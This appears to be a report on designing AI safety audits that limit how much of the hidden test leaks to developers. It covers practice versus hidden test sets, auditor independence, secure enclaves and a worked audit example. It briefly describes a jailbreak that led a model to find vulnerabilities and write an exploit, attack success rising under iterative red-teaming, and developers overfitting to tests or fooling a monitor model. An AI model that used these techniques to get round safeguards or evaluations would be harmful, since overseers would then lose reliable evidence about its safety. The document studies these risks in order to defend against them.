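Anthropic was able to do better because it obtained the underlying report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to exploit one. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government over the next two weeks, then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

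Detailed evidence helped Anthropic respond within 18 days. But it also illustrates the worry behind single-bit reporting, because Anthropic built the filter to block the behaviour described in the report. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, which makes it harder to tell how much the repair improved safety.

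Anthropic also disputed that the model had failed. It found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. It argued that if the government recalled every developer's models over so narrow a jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. But the government had published no standard. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to use in a real attack.

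The usual American duties to give reasons didn't apply, because the U.S. Code exempts most export-control work from the sections of the Administrative Procedure Act described above and from the Act's sections on judicial review. A company might still argue in court that the department had broken the Constitution or exceeded its powers. According to Lawfare, a letter of this type takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

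The secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to judge the government's motives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some people suspected the administration of singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. The article argues that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by publishing the threat and the steps needed to remove it.

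Even the letter lifting the controls left unclear what finding would lead to another withdrawal. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change".

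### Why a certifier may prefer to say little

An auditor may have commercial reasons for giving only a verdict. Alessandro Lizzeri analysed such reasons in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), using a model in which sellers know how good their products are but buyers don't. A certifier with no competitors sets its fee and decides how much to reveal about the products it tests.

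Suppose a product's value to a buyer is equally likely to be anything from minus $50 to $100, where a negative value means the product is harmful. If the certifier published the exact value of each product it tested, a seller would pay for a test only if its product was worth more than the fee. The certifier would earn the most by charging $50. A third of sellers would pay that, so it would earn about $17 for every seller in the market.

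Now suppose the certifier reports only "pass" for any product worth more than zero. Products that pass are worth $50 on average, so buyers will pay $50 for one, and they refuse anything without a certificate. The certifier can charge almost $50 to the two-thirds of sellers that pass. It earns about $33 per seller on average, twice what it makes when it reveals more.

The certifier also chooses a very low pass mark. Buyers know that a certified product isn't harmful, but they can't tell a $1 product from a $100 one. If no product were harmful, the certifier would do best by revealing nothing and certifying everyone who paid. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

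This result is about what the certifier tells buyers. The sellers already know everything about their own products, so the result doesn't show that auditors gain by withholding information from developers. But a profit-seeking auditor might want to sell a public "pass" with no score whether or not it protects the test, which is a good reason for someone other than the auditor to set the pass mark.

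### Will a paid auditor report a failure?

Lizzeri's certifier at least follows its announced policy honestly, but a real auditor may hesitate to fail a developer that pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in an experiment on 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

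For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one mattered.

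Developers usually choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues say the fee should not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again or to keep its access to the company. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income counts as a threat to its independence. AI auditors may find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier developers to work for. Brundage and colleagues also suggest standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

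The new rules address this only in part. According to Carahsoft's summary, an auditor in Illinois can't have a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still hires the auditor. In September 2026 several AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified, and warns that developers may press auditors to soften their findings or narrow the test. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the Indian evidence suggests that the worry is justified.

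Single-bit reporting could ease or worsen this pressure. An auditor that gives only a verdict has no wording to soften, and the developer can't bargain over each finding. But a timid auditor can also change a narrow fail to a pass without the report showing it. If the auditor had to publish the score and the pass mark, it would have to falsify a number to pass a model that scored 943 when the pass mark was 950, and someone who repeated the test might notice.

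### Checking a verdict the developer cannot see

Supporters of single-bit reporting can reply that a regulator or a second auditor could check the auditor's work using the full record, while the developer sees only one bit. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

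In the example with ten criteria, suppose a reviewer repeats the test on fresh items for each criterion that the model failed, and accepts a pass on the second try. A sound model would then have a 99% chance of meeting each criterion and a 90% chance of passing overall, up from 35%. More bad models would also pass. A model with one real fault, which has a 10% chance of meeting that criterion on each try and a 90% chance of meeting each of the others, would pass about 17% of the time instead of 4%. The developer would learn only whether the reviewer had upheld the verdict, which adds at most one more bit.

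Repeating a test corrects for chance, but it doesn't fix flawed questions. A second auditor that used the same 12 chemistry questions and the same list of dangerous topics would get the same wrong result, so the reviewer has to read the questions and some of the answers. The reviewer may still miss problems that the developer would notice at once, such as a setting that makes the model cut its answers short. The auditor could prevent some of these mistakes by agreeing on the settings with the developer before the test.

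A reviewer also doesn't remove a public authority's duty to give reasons, because the authority owes them to the company it has blocked. British courts have faced a similar problem in terrorism cases, where a special advocate can see secret evidence and argue for the accused person but can't discuss the evidence with them. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords ruled that this was not enough for people under strict control orders, who had to know enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. A company that can't release a product has a weaker claim than a person confined to a flat for most of the day, but an advocate who can't ask the company about the evidence may likewise not know which parts to challenge.

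Appeals reveal only the mistakes that hurt developers. If the auditor's software breaks during a test of dangerous abilities, the model may look harmless because it couldn't use its tools, and no developer will appeal a pass. A reviewer therefore needs to check a random sample of passes as well as the failures that developers dispute.

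## Which designs limit leakage and still let developers repair faults?

An auditor can help a developer repair a failed model while revealing very little about the test. The most practical way is to give developers practice items, keep the real test items secret, name the category in which the model did worst, and use fresh items for the next attempt. Secure hardware could ensure that only the agreed result leaves the test, but researchers have mostly tried this with small models.

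### Comparing the designs

The table applies each design to the invented audit of 1,000 dangerous requests in ten categories. Leakage means what one audit reveals about specific items in the hidden test set. The figures assume the developer can't read the auditor's prompts in its own logs.

| Design | Leakage per audit | Help with diagnosis | Main cost | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
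| Pass or fail only | 1 bit | Very little | One hidden test set | The auditor's marking |
| Open practice set beside a hidden test | 1 bit | High, if the practice items reproduce the fault | A second set of items | That both sets measure the same thing |
| One auditor diagnoses, another certifies | 1 bit | High | Two sets of tests and two teams | That the two auditors share no test items |
| Verdict plus the weakest category | 3.5 bits | Moderate | Enough items in every category | That the categories match real faults |
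| Fixed allowance of detailed reports | Up to 67 bits for each table of category scores | Moderate to high | Keeping count | The auditor's judgement of what counts as a new model |
| Items released once retired | None about the next set | Very high | A new test set every time | That new items are as hard as the old ones |
| Full report to a regulator, verdict to the developer | 1 bit | Very little for the developer | Expert staff at the regulator | The regulator's secrecy and competence |

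The designs can be combined, and the practice set seems the best one to start with because it gives developers something to examine without revealing which items are in the hidden set.

### Practice prompts and hidden prompts in AILuminate

The most fully documented example is AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots from the nonprofit MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, weapons and self-harm. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 per hazard, at random from the same collection. Developers can practise on one set, and MLCommons grades their systems on the other. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official test and use to check for signs of overfitting.

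MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four versions of the test. The demo has 1,200 prompts, and the offline practice test has 12,000. Both use openly available software to judge the responses. The online practice test uses MLCommons' own private judge, and the official test combines that judge with secret prompts. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow developers to discuss practice results internally but not to publish them.

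The private judge is a group of AI models whose exact make-up is secret. A developer that had the judge could build it into its product as a filter and block every response the judge marked as unsafe. The product would get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. The online practice test probably weakens the protection this secrecy gives a little, because it lets a developer learn how the judge marks different responses.

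AILuminate gives each system one of five grades overall and another for each hazard, rather than only a pass or fail. Four of these grades depend on how often the system gives unacceptable responses compared with a reference based on small, openly available models. If the reference fails on 240 of the 12,000 prompts, a system with at most 120 failures gets "Very Good", one with 121 to 359 gets "Good", one with 360 to 719 gets "Fair", and anything worse gets "Poor". "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of 0.1%, or 12 failures.

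Thirteen grades on a five-step scale can carry at most 30 bits. By the information formula used earlier, that could raise the average score on 12,000 reused prompts by up to 3 percentage points, so a set this large can support a fairly detailed report. But 3 points is 360 prompts, and "Excellent" allows only 12 failures, so the formula can't guarantee that a model earned the top grade without help from leakage.

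MLCommons relies partly on rules to prevent overfitting. For instance, developers must not tune a system to selectively refuse questions about the hazard topics, and those who break the rules can be permanently banned. However, according to Ghosh and colleagues' list of safeguards, the first version did not strictly limit the number of evaluations per developer. MLCommons must also be able to reach the system through a hosting service or an API for the official test, so some developers may be able to log the secret prompts.

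Errors by the judge are the largest known source of uncertainty, and the possible error in a result can span several grades. The prompts are also fixed, while a determined attacker would adjust theirs. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attacks from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. A system could therefore do well on both the practice and hidden prompts and still be easy to attack.

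MLCommons has since extended the approach and lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese, and a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks. Its publication *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports a total of 109 models tested.

### How similar should the two sets be?

ARC-AGI-3, a current test in the ARC series, puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar grid world, where it has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, the test has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, publishes results for each public environment but only aggregate scores for the others. It doesn't accept public scores as a valid measure of progress because developers can tune their systems to the public environments.

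*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that developers can overfit even to a private test if the public items are too similar to the hidden ones. A developer that trains on the public items would then improve on the hidden items too, but might not improve on anything else. The gap between its public and hidden scores would be zero, as with the typed English requests discussed earlier.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes a programming test with 731 published problems and 858 similar ones kept back to test for overfitting later. The two sets come from different software projects, so a model that has learned only the habits of the published projects should do worse on the problems kept back.

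A safety auditor could combine the two approaches. Of 1,000 hidden items, 800 might come from the same collection as the practice set and 200 might use conditions the auditor has not announced, such as requests in Portuguese. If a model handled 97% of the first group safely but only 85% of the second, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance. The auditor would know that the model was less safe under the new conditions, perhaps because the developer had prepared too narrowly.

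### What research says about mixing open and hidden tests

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a test's content should be kept private and its design made public. Content includes the questions and answer keys, while design includes what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. As an example of what can happen when questions are public, they note that GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers.

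Truong and colleagues compare five tests, including the SAT, which American universities use in admissions, and a US government test of face recognition software. In the government test, the software's developers never see the test images, but the public gets detailed reports on the results, including whether the software makes more mistakes with some demographic groups. So a test can stay secret while its results are reported in detail, at least when developers can't reconstruct the test from those results. Truong and colleagues also conclude that test makers must keep replacing hidden items.

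Their distinction is less clear about the pass mark, because they say scoring thresholds should stay private but elsewhere want scoring methods to be public. Publishing an audit's pass mark seems better, because the developer can object to it in advance and learns nothing about the questions from it.

Truong and colleagues base their case on economic theory and existing tests rather than an experiment. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), simulates six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks over 40 months. In some runs, language models played the companies, regulator and investors. The paper compares each benchmark's published score with how satisfied the customers it best matched would be, to see whether hiding the test brings the two closer.

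Switching from all public to all private tests narrowed the difference on ten benchmarks and widened it on three (Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning). On those three, the difference widened in all ten runs with language models.

The scores changed because the hidden items weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. If a clinical test should give 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, a model that scores 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning should get 60.5 overall. If the hidden items give knowledge only 45% of the weight, the score rises to 66.5, although the model is no more useful to doctors. When Dave and colleagues gave the hidden tests the same mix of skills as the public ones, no benchmark showed a consistent change in either direction.

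Dave and colleagues also simulated a mixture of eight public benchmarks, three partly private ones and two fully private ones. This can't show whether mixing is better, because any effect of the mixture depends on which benchmarks were private. The researchers chose how far the hidden tests would differ from the public ones, so the simulation can only suggest what to look for on real leaderboards. But it does give auditors a reason to check that their hidden items still measure what they have announced. In the example above, the 200 items with unannounced conditions should test the same kinds of danger as the rest, in the same proportions.

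### Ways to give more help

A practice set doesn't help much if the fault doesn't show up in it, so an auditor may want to add information from the hidden test. The smallest addition is the name of the weakest category when a model fails. With ten categories, there are 11 possible reports, so each report carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits. If the auditor reused the same 1,000 items, this would raise the ceiling on the average score gap from 1.9 points to 3.5.

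Naming a category helps only if the categories match the fault. A model that is weak in Portuguese might, by chance, do slightly worse on chemistry than on other subjects, and its developer would then waste months on chemistry. The auditor could avoid this by also sorting the items by language. A report that named one of ten subjects or five languages would carry 4 bits, only slightly more than before.

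Setting a separate pass mark for each category allows a larger gap between a model's score and its true performance, because each verdict would depend on only 100 items. With that many items, a single bit allows an average gap of up to 5.9 points. AILuminate avoids much of this problem by having 1,000 prompts for each hazard.

Auditors could also limit the total information they release about each model. To keep the ceiling at 5 points on 1,000 reused items, the auditor can release about 7 bits, enough for seven pass-or-fail verdicts or two reports that name the weakest category. A single table of category scores, at up to 67 bits, would exceed the limit. The auditor would need a rule for when a changed model counts as new, so that a developer couldn't reset the limit by renaming its model.

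Releasing retired items helps developers most with repairs, since they can read every question and response. It doesn't reveal which items are in the next set, but over several rounds developers can learn what the auditor tends to ask, as in the repeated game described earlier. The retired items must also be replaced, and if an expert needs half an hour to write and check each new one, 1,000 items take 500 hours.

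A separate auditor could help the developer diagnose faults instead. It would write its own tests, share all its findings with the developer and have no part in the final decision. A second auditor would then run the hidden test and report only the verdict. This would avoid a conflict of interest that Truong and colleagues see at Scale AI, but only if the two auditors didn't share test items or staff. Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on private tests. Its training data might resemble its test questions, which would favour its clients.

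Sending the full report to a regulator adds a check on the auditor but doesn't help the developer repair the model. The regulator could advise the developer, but that advice would also reveal information and should count towards the leakage allowance.

### Enforcing the limit with secure hardware

All these designs depend on people keeping secrets. Either the developer has to trust the auditor with its model, or the auditor has to trust the developer with the test items it sends to the developer's servers. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into, could remove much of this need for trust.

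OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains two features that make this possible. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, so people can encrypt data that only this chip can read. The chip also produces a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the software it is running. Anyone who has inspected the software can compare its fingerprint with the chip's before sending data.

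Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this idea into a procedure for AI audits:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit program and the test items.
2. The enclave starts up and produces a signed statement of which software it is running.
3. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in its encrypted program and test items.
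4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result.
5. It publishes a signed record that links the result to the fingerprints of the model, the program and the test items.

Schnabl and colleagues released a score. The enclave's own software, which anyone can inspect, could instead compare the score with the pass mark and release only "pass" or "fail". Each run would then release at most one bit through its official output, even if the auditor had hidden malicious code in the audit program. This would also protect the developer, because extracting the model one bit at a time would take an unreasonable number of runs.

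The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud service with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. At these rates, an audit with 1,000 items and 1,000 tokens per item would cost $58 instead of $1.20. The added expense is minor, but the audit would take more than six days on one machine instead of about 80 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expected that secure graphics processors could reduce the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary testing.

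Model size is a bigger obstacle. The researchers had to compress even this small model to fit it into the enclave, which lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 58.9% to 51.4%. In an audit with a fixed pass mark, compression alone could change the verdict. Frontier models need many graphics processors working together, and secure graphics processors could not yet do this when Schnabl and colleagues wrote.

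An enclave can also check a developer's conduct. An openly available language model inside it could read the developer's private records and answer one agreed question each week, such as whether the developer had trained on a model's chain of thought. An open-source prototype exists, though it isn't ready for routine use. Since both sides can study their own copies of the language model, a dishonest developer could search beforehand for wording that fools it.

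Secure hardware leaves several other problems unsolved:

- Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such chips. Using chips from several manufacturers makes the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one of them could expose the model and the test items.
- The signed record proves which model the auditor tested, but not that customers are using the same one. To prove that, the developer would have to serve customers from enclaves too.
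- The enclave runs a bad test as faithfully as a good one. If the agreed program releases only the verdict, even the auditor can't read the responses and find a faulty question. The program should therefore also produce an encrypted transcript that only a regulator or reviewer can open.
- The enclave in the prototype keeps no memory between runs, so it can't count a developer's attempts. The public record could do this instead, as long as it includes the failures.

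Another risk is that the developer insists on reading everything that runs on its model. In OpenMined's system, the model's owner reviews the auditor's code before it runs. Bucknall and colleagues object that designs like this protect the developer's secrets but not the auditor's. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor shares its program and test items only with the regulator. This protects the auditor's secrets, but the developer can't inspect the audit program and has to rely on the regulator and the enclave to limit what it does.

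Bucknall and colleagues also suggest letting a neutral organisation see both the model and the test. This would work today with models of any size, but developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation, and everyone would have to trust the organisation.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the auditor in the invented audit writes 3,000 items to the same plan and divides them at random into three sets of 1,000, one for practice and two hidden. It publishes the ten categories and the pass mark of 950, gives the developer the practice set, and agrees to at most two attempts. The developer hands over a frozen version of its model before each test.

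On the first hidden set, the model scores 98 in each of nine categories and 58 in chemistry, for a total of 940. The auditor tells the developer "fail, weakest in chemistry" and sends the full record to a regulator.

The developer takes the 100 chemistry items from the practice set, studies 50 and sets the other 50 aside. The model fails 20 of the first 50, and 17 of those present the request as homework. This framing is a likely cause of the failures, which the developer could not have found from the verdict alone. The developer writes several hundred new tests that present dangerous requests as homework in all ten subjects, and finds a milder form of the same fault in biology. It retrains the model on varied material that doesn't copy the practice items, and checks that the model still helps with harmless homework. The repaired model handles 48 of the 50 items set aside safely.

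The auditor then uses the second hidden set. The model scores 967 and passes, and the certificate states that this was the second attempt.

| Step | What the developer learns | Most it reveals about the first hidden set | Most it reveals about the second hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | Fail, weakest in chemistry | 3.5 bits | 0 |
| Repair | Every practice item and response | 0 | 0 |
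| Second audit | Pass | 0 | 3.5 bits |

The total is at most 6.9 bits, compared with about 24 million in the full transcripts of one audit. The developer had no information about the particular items in the second set while repairing the model, so the repair could not have exploited their quirks. If the auditor had reused the first set to save 500 hours of work, the score could have been up to 3.5 points too high on average. Fresh items also protect the second attempt if the developer secretly logged the first.

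A model can still pass by luck. With a true score of 94%, it would have about a 19% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

The scheme works less well if the practice set doesn't reproduce the fault. Suppose the first hidden set contained 42 chemistry requests, each spread over several turns of conversation, and the practice set contained no multi-turn requests. The developer would score close to 100 on the practice chemistry items and not know what to repair. The auditor could then release five of the failed items with the model's responses and stop using those items in tests. This would reveal that the hidden set used multi-turn requests, so the second test should include other conditions that the developer hasn't seen.

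The auditor could release the whole first set at that point, since it won't use those items to test this developer again. But it may want to use them for other developers' models, and every released item reveals a little more of what the auditor looks for. Five items would probably be enough for a competent developer to notice that all the conversations had several turns.
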